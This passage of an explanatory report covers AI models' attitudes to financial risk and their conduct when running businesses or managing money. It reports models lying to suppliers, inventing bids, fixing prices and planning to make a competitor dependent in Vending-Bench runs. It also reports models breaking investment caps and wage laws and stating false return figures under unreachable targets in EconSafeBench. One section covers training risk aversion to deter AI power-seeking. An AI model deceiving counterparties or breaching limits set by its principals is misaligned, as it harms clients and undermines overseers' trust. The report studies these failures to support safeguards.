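The question worked in all seven models, while the warning weakened the response to both mistakes and real changes. This is a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and wrote clear replies for the clients. A real client may not know why their answer changed. The audit also did not measure whether anybody would have been richer or happier as a result. Still, asking takes little effort, and it means the model doesn't have to choose between obeying a mistaken answer and ignoring a sincere one.

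### Can developers set the attitude by training?

An operator could choose a model whose attitude to risk already suits the client, which is the main use Mikaelson and colleagues intend for their benchmark. If no model fits, they suggest retraining one whose attitude varies between settings, since it might need less retraining than others, but they did not test this.

Developers can also train a model's attitude to risk directly, though the largest experiments aren't aimed at investment advice. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes the safeguard behind the character training described earlier. It would make AI systems so risk-averse about their own resources that a modest payment would keep them from gambling on seizing power. An AI with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars, would slightly prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. However,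 developers can afford to train only on small gambles, while the attitude matters most when the stakes are enormous.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskAverseOOD, a benchmark that tests whether risk aversion learned at small stakes carries over to very large ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it choices with astronomically large prizes. One option, "Cooperate", gave a higher chance of a smaller payoff, and the risky alternative gave a lower chance of a vastly larger one.

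| Training method | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of risk-averse choices | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Vectors added to the model's activations | 39% |

Much of the trained caution therefore carried over, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in Qwen models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and in two other model families. But even the best versions took the risky option about a third of the time. They conclude that the method is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

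In September 2026, Dhoot and colleagues trained a written character into four models, which had side effects. One model, Gemma 4 31B, chose too cautiously on every question in a test of gambles where an agent with the intended risk aversion would be nearly indifferent. All four models expressed a stronger preference for immediate rewards on a questionnaire. That would be an unwelcome trait in a model that manages a pension, if it affected the model's decisions as well as its answers.

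The training could also harm clients if it worked too well. An agent with Forethought's example utility function would consider an even chance of $1 million or nothing worth about $69. That attitude may be useful when an AI system is managing its own resources, but it would be disastrous if applied to a client's savings. Since the trained character partly carried over to another user's money, developers who want both safety and good advice would need to train the system to treat its own resources and clients' money differently.

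A model with an adjustable attitude to risk might make this easier. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single model to operate at different levels of risk aversion, including levels it did not see in training. However, the method comes from research on preventing rare but harmful answers, which is a different task from deciding how much of a client's money to put at risk.

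## What happens when models are given money to manage?

Newer models usually earn more than older ones when researchers give them a small business to run. Their best results still fall far short of what a skilled person could probably earn, and several of the strongest models have lied to suppliers or fixed prices to raise their profits. Trading contests provide much less evidence, because a few weeks or months is too short a time to distinguish skill from luck.

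Running a business or a portfolio is harder than choosing between gambles, because each decision affects the next and nobody supplies the odds. Preferences measured in single choices may not carry over to these tasks. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested open models in both settings in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper. When asked to divide a sum between themselves and another party, most models chose a near-equal split. The researchers also simulated a job search, in which a worker accepts a wage offer or waits for a better one, and used the choices to infer how much the models valued future income. These choices were harder to reconcile with any stable preference than those in the one-off games, and harder to steer.

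### A year with a simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench 2, a test from the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers act in bad faith, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

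Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The table compares that figure with results that Futurism and TechFeed reported in 2026.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |

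The human figure is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not a person's actual result, so the last column is only a rough guide. Claude Opus 4.8, released between the two Claude models in the table, was a step back in performance, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Five runs are few if results vary widely from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is $3,000 for each model. The difference between two five-run averages then has a standard error of

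3,000 × √(2/5) ≈ 1,900 dollars

and luck could plausibly explain the $3,200 gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. If the standard deviation is only $1,000, the standard error is about $630 and luck is a very unlikely explanation. A ranking by average balance therefore needs the spread of the individual runs beside it. The spread would also give some idea of how much risk each model took, which the average doesn't show. A model that orders huge amounts of stock might go bankrupt in one run and still have the highest average.

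### Higher profits and worse conduct

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview deceived others and sought power over them while trying to maximise their own balances. Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less. It still joined price cartels, though less often, and the company found none of the deception it had seen before.

The improvement in conduct did not last. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor was quoting a lower price. The model had also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

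Opus 5 also invented supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Yet it was the most cautious of the leading models in the realistic gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues posed, and it refused good bets with teachers' pensions. A model can evidently be averse to risk and still willing to deceive a supplier, so tests of one trait give little information about the other.

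In July, Opus 5 competed against two other models, and all three could email, trade with and pay one another. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. One round isn't enough to show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Opus 5, particularly when each model's balance depends on what the others do.

Cheating of this kind is also a bet, although a simulation may leave out the possible loss. Suppose a cartel adds $2,000 to a shop's profits but carries a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine. The expected fine is $5,000, so even a risk-neutral owner with no scruples should refuse. If the simulation has no fines, the cartel simply adds $2,000 to the final balance and raises any score based on it. Vending-Bench therefore shows what models do when profit is the goal and nobody enforces the rules, but not whether they would weigh a real penalty correctly.

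### Real shops with real customers

Anthropic ran a similar test with real goods in its San Francisco office. The shop began as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss.

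In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as this phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London. But the models weren't all that changed. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, collect payment before ordering and browse suppliers' websites. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. The employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stronger models.

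The agent's understanding of financial risk remained poor. An employee asked it to fix a price now for onions to buy in January. A second agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The employee would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference in price:

payment by the shop = 400 × (January price − 0.65) dollars

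If the January price doubled to $1.30, the shop would owe $260. It could gain at most $260, if onions became worthless, but its possible loss had no upper limit. The price came from the middle of a supplier's current range, and the agent's message contained no forecast for January. If prices stayed the same on average, the shop was taking this risk for an expected profit of zero. The agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

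Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that their machine went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. Tests that use on-screen gambles can't reveal this weakness because nobody in them tries to persuade the model.

The early tests involved small sums. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines with combined sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. In April 2026 the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna hired staff successfully but made scheduling errors and placed large, unnecessary orders. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*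 (2026) described an odd mix of stock with far too many candles.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, a local news site visited and found no customers in the shop, which was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's summary. Luna's forecast is consistent with models' overconfidence about their own work, though one forecast is weak evidence.

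A café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that business was booming after two weeks. That is too short a time to judge a café, especially one that people may visit because an AI runs it. Neither business lets us compare models, since each had one agent and one location.

These ventures are also less autonomous than they look, because people help run them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise of the office shop as an agent running a business with no human input, but people stacked the shelves and rescued the agent from bad deals with customers. In the second phase, the agent also had no access to a payment system and had to go through a person for every purchase.

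### How long would a trading contest have to last?

In a trading contest, several models receive the same sum and trade for a set period, either at live prices or in a replay of past ones. This seems a direct test of whether stronger models invest better, but the arithmetic is discouraging. Let a be a model's true yearly advantage over the market and s the standard deviation of the yearly difference between their returns. After T years, the advantage equals two standard errors when

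T = (2s/a)²

An advantage of 5 percentage points a year over a benchmark would be an excellent record for a professional investor. If that advantage has a standard deviation of 20 points from year to year, it would take 64 years of returns for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

Over three months, the same model would have an expected lead of 1.25 points and a standard deviation of 10, so it would trail the market about 45% of the time. If six models with no skill entered the contest and traded independently, the best of them would beat the market by about 13 points on average, by luck alone.

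Ranking models by final balance also favours recklessness. A model that takes three times as much risk as its rivals is more likely to finish either first or last, so someone who looks only at the winner could mistake risk-taking for good judgement.

Replaying past markets is a cheap way to test many models, but a hundred runs over the same three months still test them in only one set of market conditions. If every model that bought technology shares did well, their gains may reflect a rise in those shares rather than skill. A model may also have read about the period during training, in which case the replay partly tests its memory. A useful contest would cover many separate periods after the model's training ended and report position sizes and the largest loss alongside the return. Until then, contests are better evidence of a model's trading habits, such as how often it trades, how much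 it borrows and whether it obeys its limits, than of its skill.

### Breaking the rules to reach a target

A model's conduct is easier to measure than its investment skill, because a breach of a limit is visible at once. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduced EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in portfolio management, market making, financial advice and credit, hiring, and online platforms. The models act through software tools, such as one that sets a wage, so researchers can check what the models did as well as what they wrote.

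The benchmark covers four types of violation. A rule violation means breaking an explicit limit, such as a cap on one risky asset. Deception includes false figures, omitted risks and hidden fees. Discrimination means treating similar people differently because of a protected attribute, and a privacy violation means using information for an unauthorised purpose. The table gives the share of actions that were violations for four of the eight models.

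| Model | Rules | Deception | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 2.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 14.3% | 1.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.3% | 26.7% | 28.6% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% | 22.9% | 57.0% | 35.4% |

Overall rates ran from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest model. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-5.4 mini on everything except privacy, where the two were about equal. Greater capability therefore seems to help agents most in keeping to clear limits and least in judging what information they may use. GPT-5.4 mini and the other four models had overall rates between 24% and 29%. The models tested don't include the strongest of late 2026.

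Each case came in three versions: the user asked for the violation, someone else, such as a manager, pressed for it, or nobody asked and the model just had a target to meet. For most models, the third version produced the fewest violations overall, but the cap on a risky asset was a worrying exception for some models. No model broke the cap when the user asked it to, but GPT-5.4 mini broke it in 92% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 94% when they were given only a return target.

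In a similar test, a client mentioned a competitor's higher returns and the model had to state the true historical return of its own product. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 were among the safest models overall, but they gave a false figure in 52% and 62% of cases without being asked to lie, compared with 31% for Qwen2.5 7B, the weakest model. They never gave a false figure when the user asked for one, apparently because an explicit request makes the violation easy to recognise.

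### When the target becomes impossible

Ling and colleagues also ran the models for 30 periods with a memory of earlier ones, and raised the target every ten periods. A short calculation shows why this creates pressure to break a cap. Suppose a risky asset returns 15% on average, everything else returns 5%, and the fund may hold at most 20% of the risky asset. The highest expected return within the rules is

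0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7%

A manager told to earn 10% would have to put half the fund in the risky asset, which is more than the cap allows. The correct response is to stay within the cap, miss the target and explain why.

The table shows how often each model broke the cap, first in single decisions with no request and then as the target rose.

| Model | Single decisions | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
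|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 90% | 77% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 92% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

No model broke the cap when the target stayed at its first level, so the rising target must have caused the violations. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had looked almost perfectly safe in single decisions, but they broke the cap nearly every time once they couldn't reach the target legally. Testing them only on single decisions, or only for the first ten periods, would not have revealed this.

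Ling and colleagues emphasise that compliance collapsed suddenly. The collapse was sudden partly because the target rose in steps, and every decision after a step was made under the same impossible target. A slowly rising target might have produced a slower decline.

The same models behaved differently in hiring, where the target eventually implied a monthly wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never paid below the minimum, but the other five did in 47% to 100% of their decisions in the last ten periods. GPT-5.4 obeyed the wage law but ignored the investment cap under similar pressure. Perhaps its training covered minimum wages more thoroughly, or the harm to a worker was easier to see than the harm to an investor.

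### Advice with a person deciding

The evidence is more encouraging when investors use a model only for advice and make the decisions themselves. Baldinger (November 2026) found that adoption moved 7.6 percentage points from single stocks to index funds and cut investors' return loss by 0.43 percentage points. If that is a yearly figure, it is worth $43 a year on a $10,000 portfolio. Her data came from the platform she studied, which has an interest in a favourable result, so a replication with another company's customers would be valuable.

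*The Double-Edged Mind*, a working paper from the Frankfurt institute SAFE, tested advice in an experiment with 374 people and real incentives. Some could use a chatbot, some a search engine, and some neither. The paper found that people with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, and that chatbots strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation of what they already believe. A person who makes the final decision can catch a model's mistakes, but this tendency may also lead them to use the model to defend their own mistakes.

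### Which limits does the evidence support?

The first is to test a model with the same stakes, length and pressure as the job it will do. Several frontier models become more cautious as sums rise from $10 to $10 million, and EconSafeBench shows that a model can stay within a cap for ten periods and then exceed it. A firm can use imaginary money, as long as the test includes large sums, hostile counterparties and at least one target that the model can't reach legally.

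Caps on positions and losses belong in the software that carries out orders. In EconSafeBench, the tools accepted illegal wages and oversized positions. A tool that rejected any trade above the cap would have prevented every breach, however aggressively the model pursued its target. The slot-machine experiments also support this, since models rarely went bankrupt when each bet was fixed at $10.

Suppose a model manages $100,000 and believes it has a 60% chance of winning an even-odds bet, when the true chance is 45%. If it maximises expected value without limits, it stakes everything on the first bet and has a 55% chance of losing it all. If each bet is instead capped at $2,000 and the model must stop once it has lost $10,000, it still makes bad bets, losing an average of $200 on each. It has a 73% chance of losing $10,000 before it gains $10,000, but even if it does, the client keeps $90,000.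 A loss limit alone is weaker protection, because a price can fall 30% overnight, well past the limit, before anyone can sell. A cap on each position limits the loss when that happens.

Caps don't correct the estimates that caused the losses, so a firm should also check the model's probabilities. It can record each estimate before the outcome is known and compare the two later. If events the model rated at 75% have happened 45% of the time, the firm should size its bets as if the chance were 45%. A hundred comparable records are enough to estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points either way (one standard error). The correction will fail if the new work is harder than the old, because models lower their estimates too little for harder tasks.

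Human approval matters most for irreversible actions, such as signing a lease, hiring someone or agreeing to a contract with unlimited losses. In Project Vend, people stopped the onion contract and an offer to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A second AI agent was a poor substitute for human approval. This chief executive agent refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the chief executive and shopkeeper agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. An approver needs different weaknesses from the agent it supervises and few enough requests to read them properly, which is a reason to allow small, reversible purchases without review.

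Brokers have begun to impose their own limits. According to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*, Robinhood confines an AI agent to a separate account, while Interactive Brokers lets AI give advice but not trade. The German bank Scalable Capital connects customers' live accounts to outside models. A separate account limits losses to what the customer has moved into it, provided that the agent can't borrow.

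### What regulators already require

Some financial rules in force in 2026 already require limits of this kind, although they predate language-model agents. Ling and colleagues drew on several of them to set the limits in EconSafeBench. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, from 2010, requires brokers with market access to have controls that prevent erroneous or excessive orders. The broker still has this duty when a language model is connected to the order system. The rule also places the check between the decision and the market, as the evidence supports.

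The European Union's 2009 UCITS directive requires retail investment funds to diversify by limiting how much they can put into a single holding. Based on the results above, GPT-5.4 would have broken such a limit in every decision after the return target first rose. A fund that lets a model choose its investments therefore can't rely on the model to stay within the limit when a return target becomes hard to reach.

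The EU's 2014 MiFID II directive requires firms to make sure that a product suits the client before they recommend it. EconSafeBench tested this duty by having models act as advisers with a sales target towards which riskier products counted double. When nobody pressed for a violation, seven of the eight models always respected the client's stated tolerance for risk, while Qwen2.5 7B ignored it in 19% of cases. Under pressure from another person, o3-mini ignored it in 21% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 88%, but GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5 still always respected it. Respecting the stated tolerance is only part of the duty, because the client's answer may be wrong, and a model that never asks again will then follow that answer and recommend an unsuitable portfolio.
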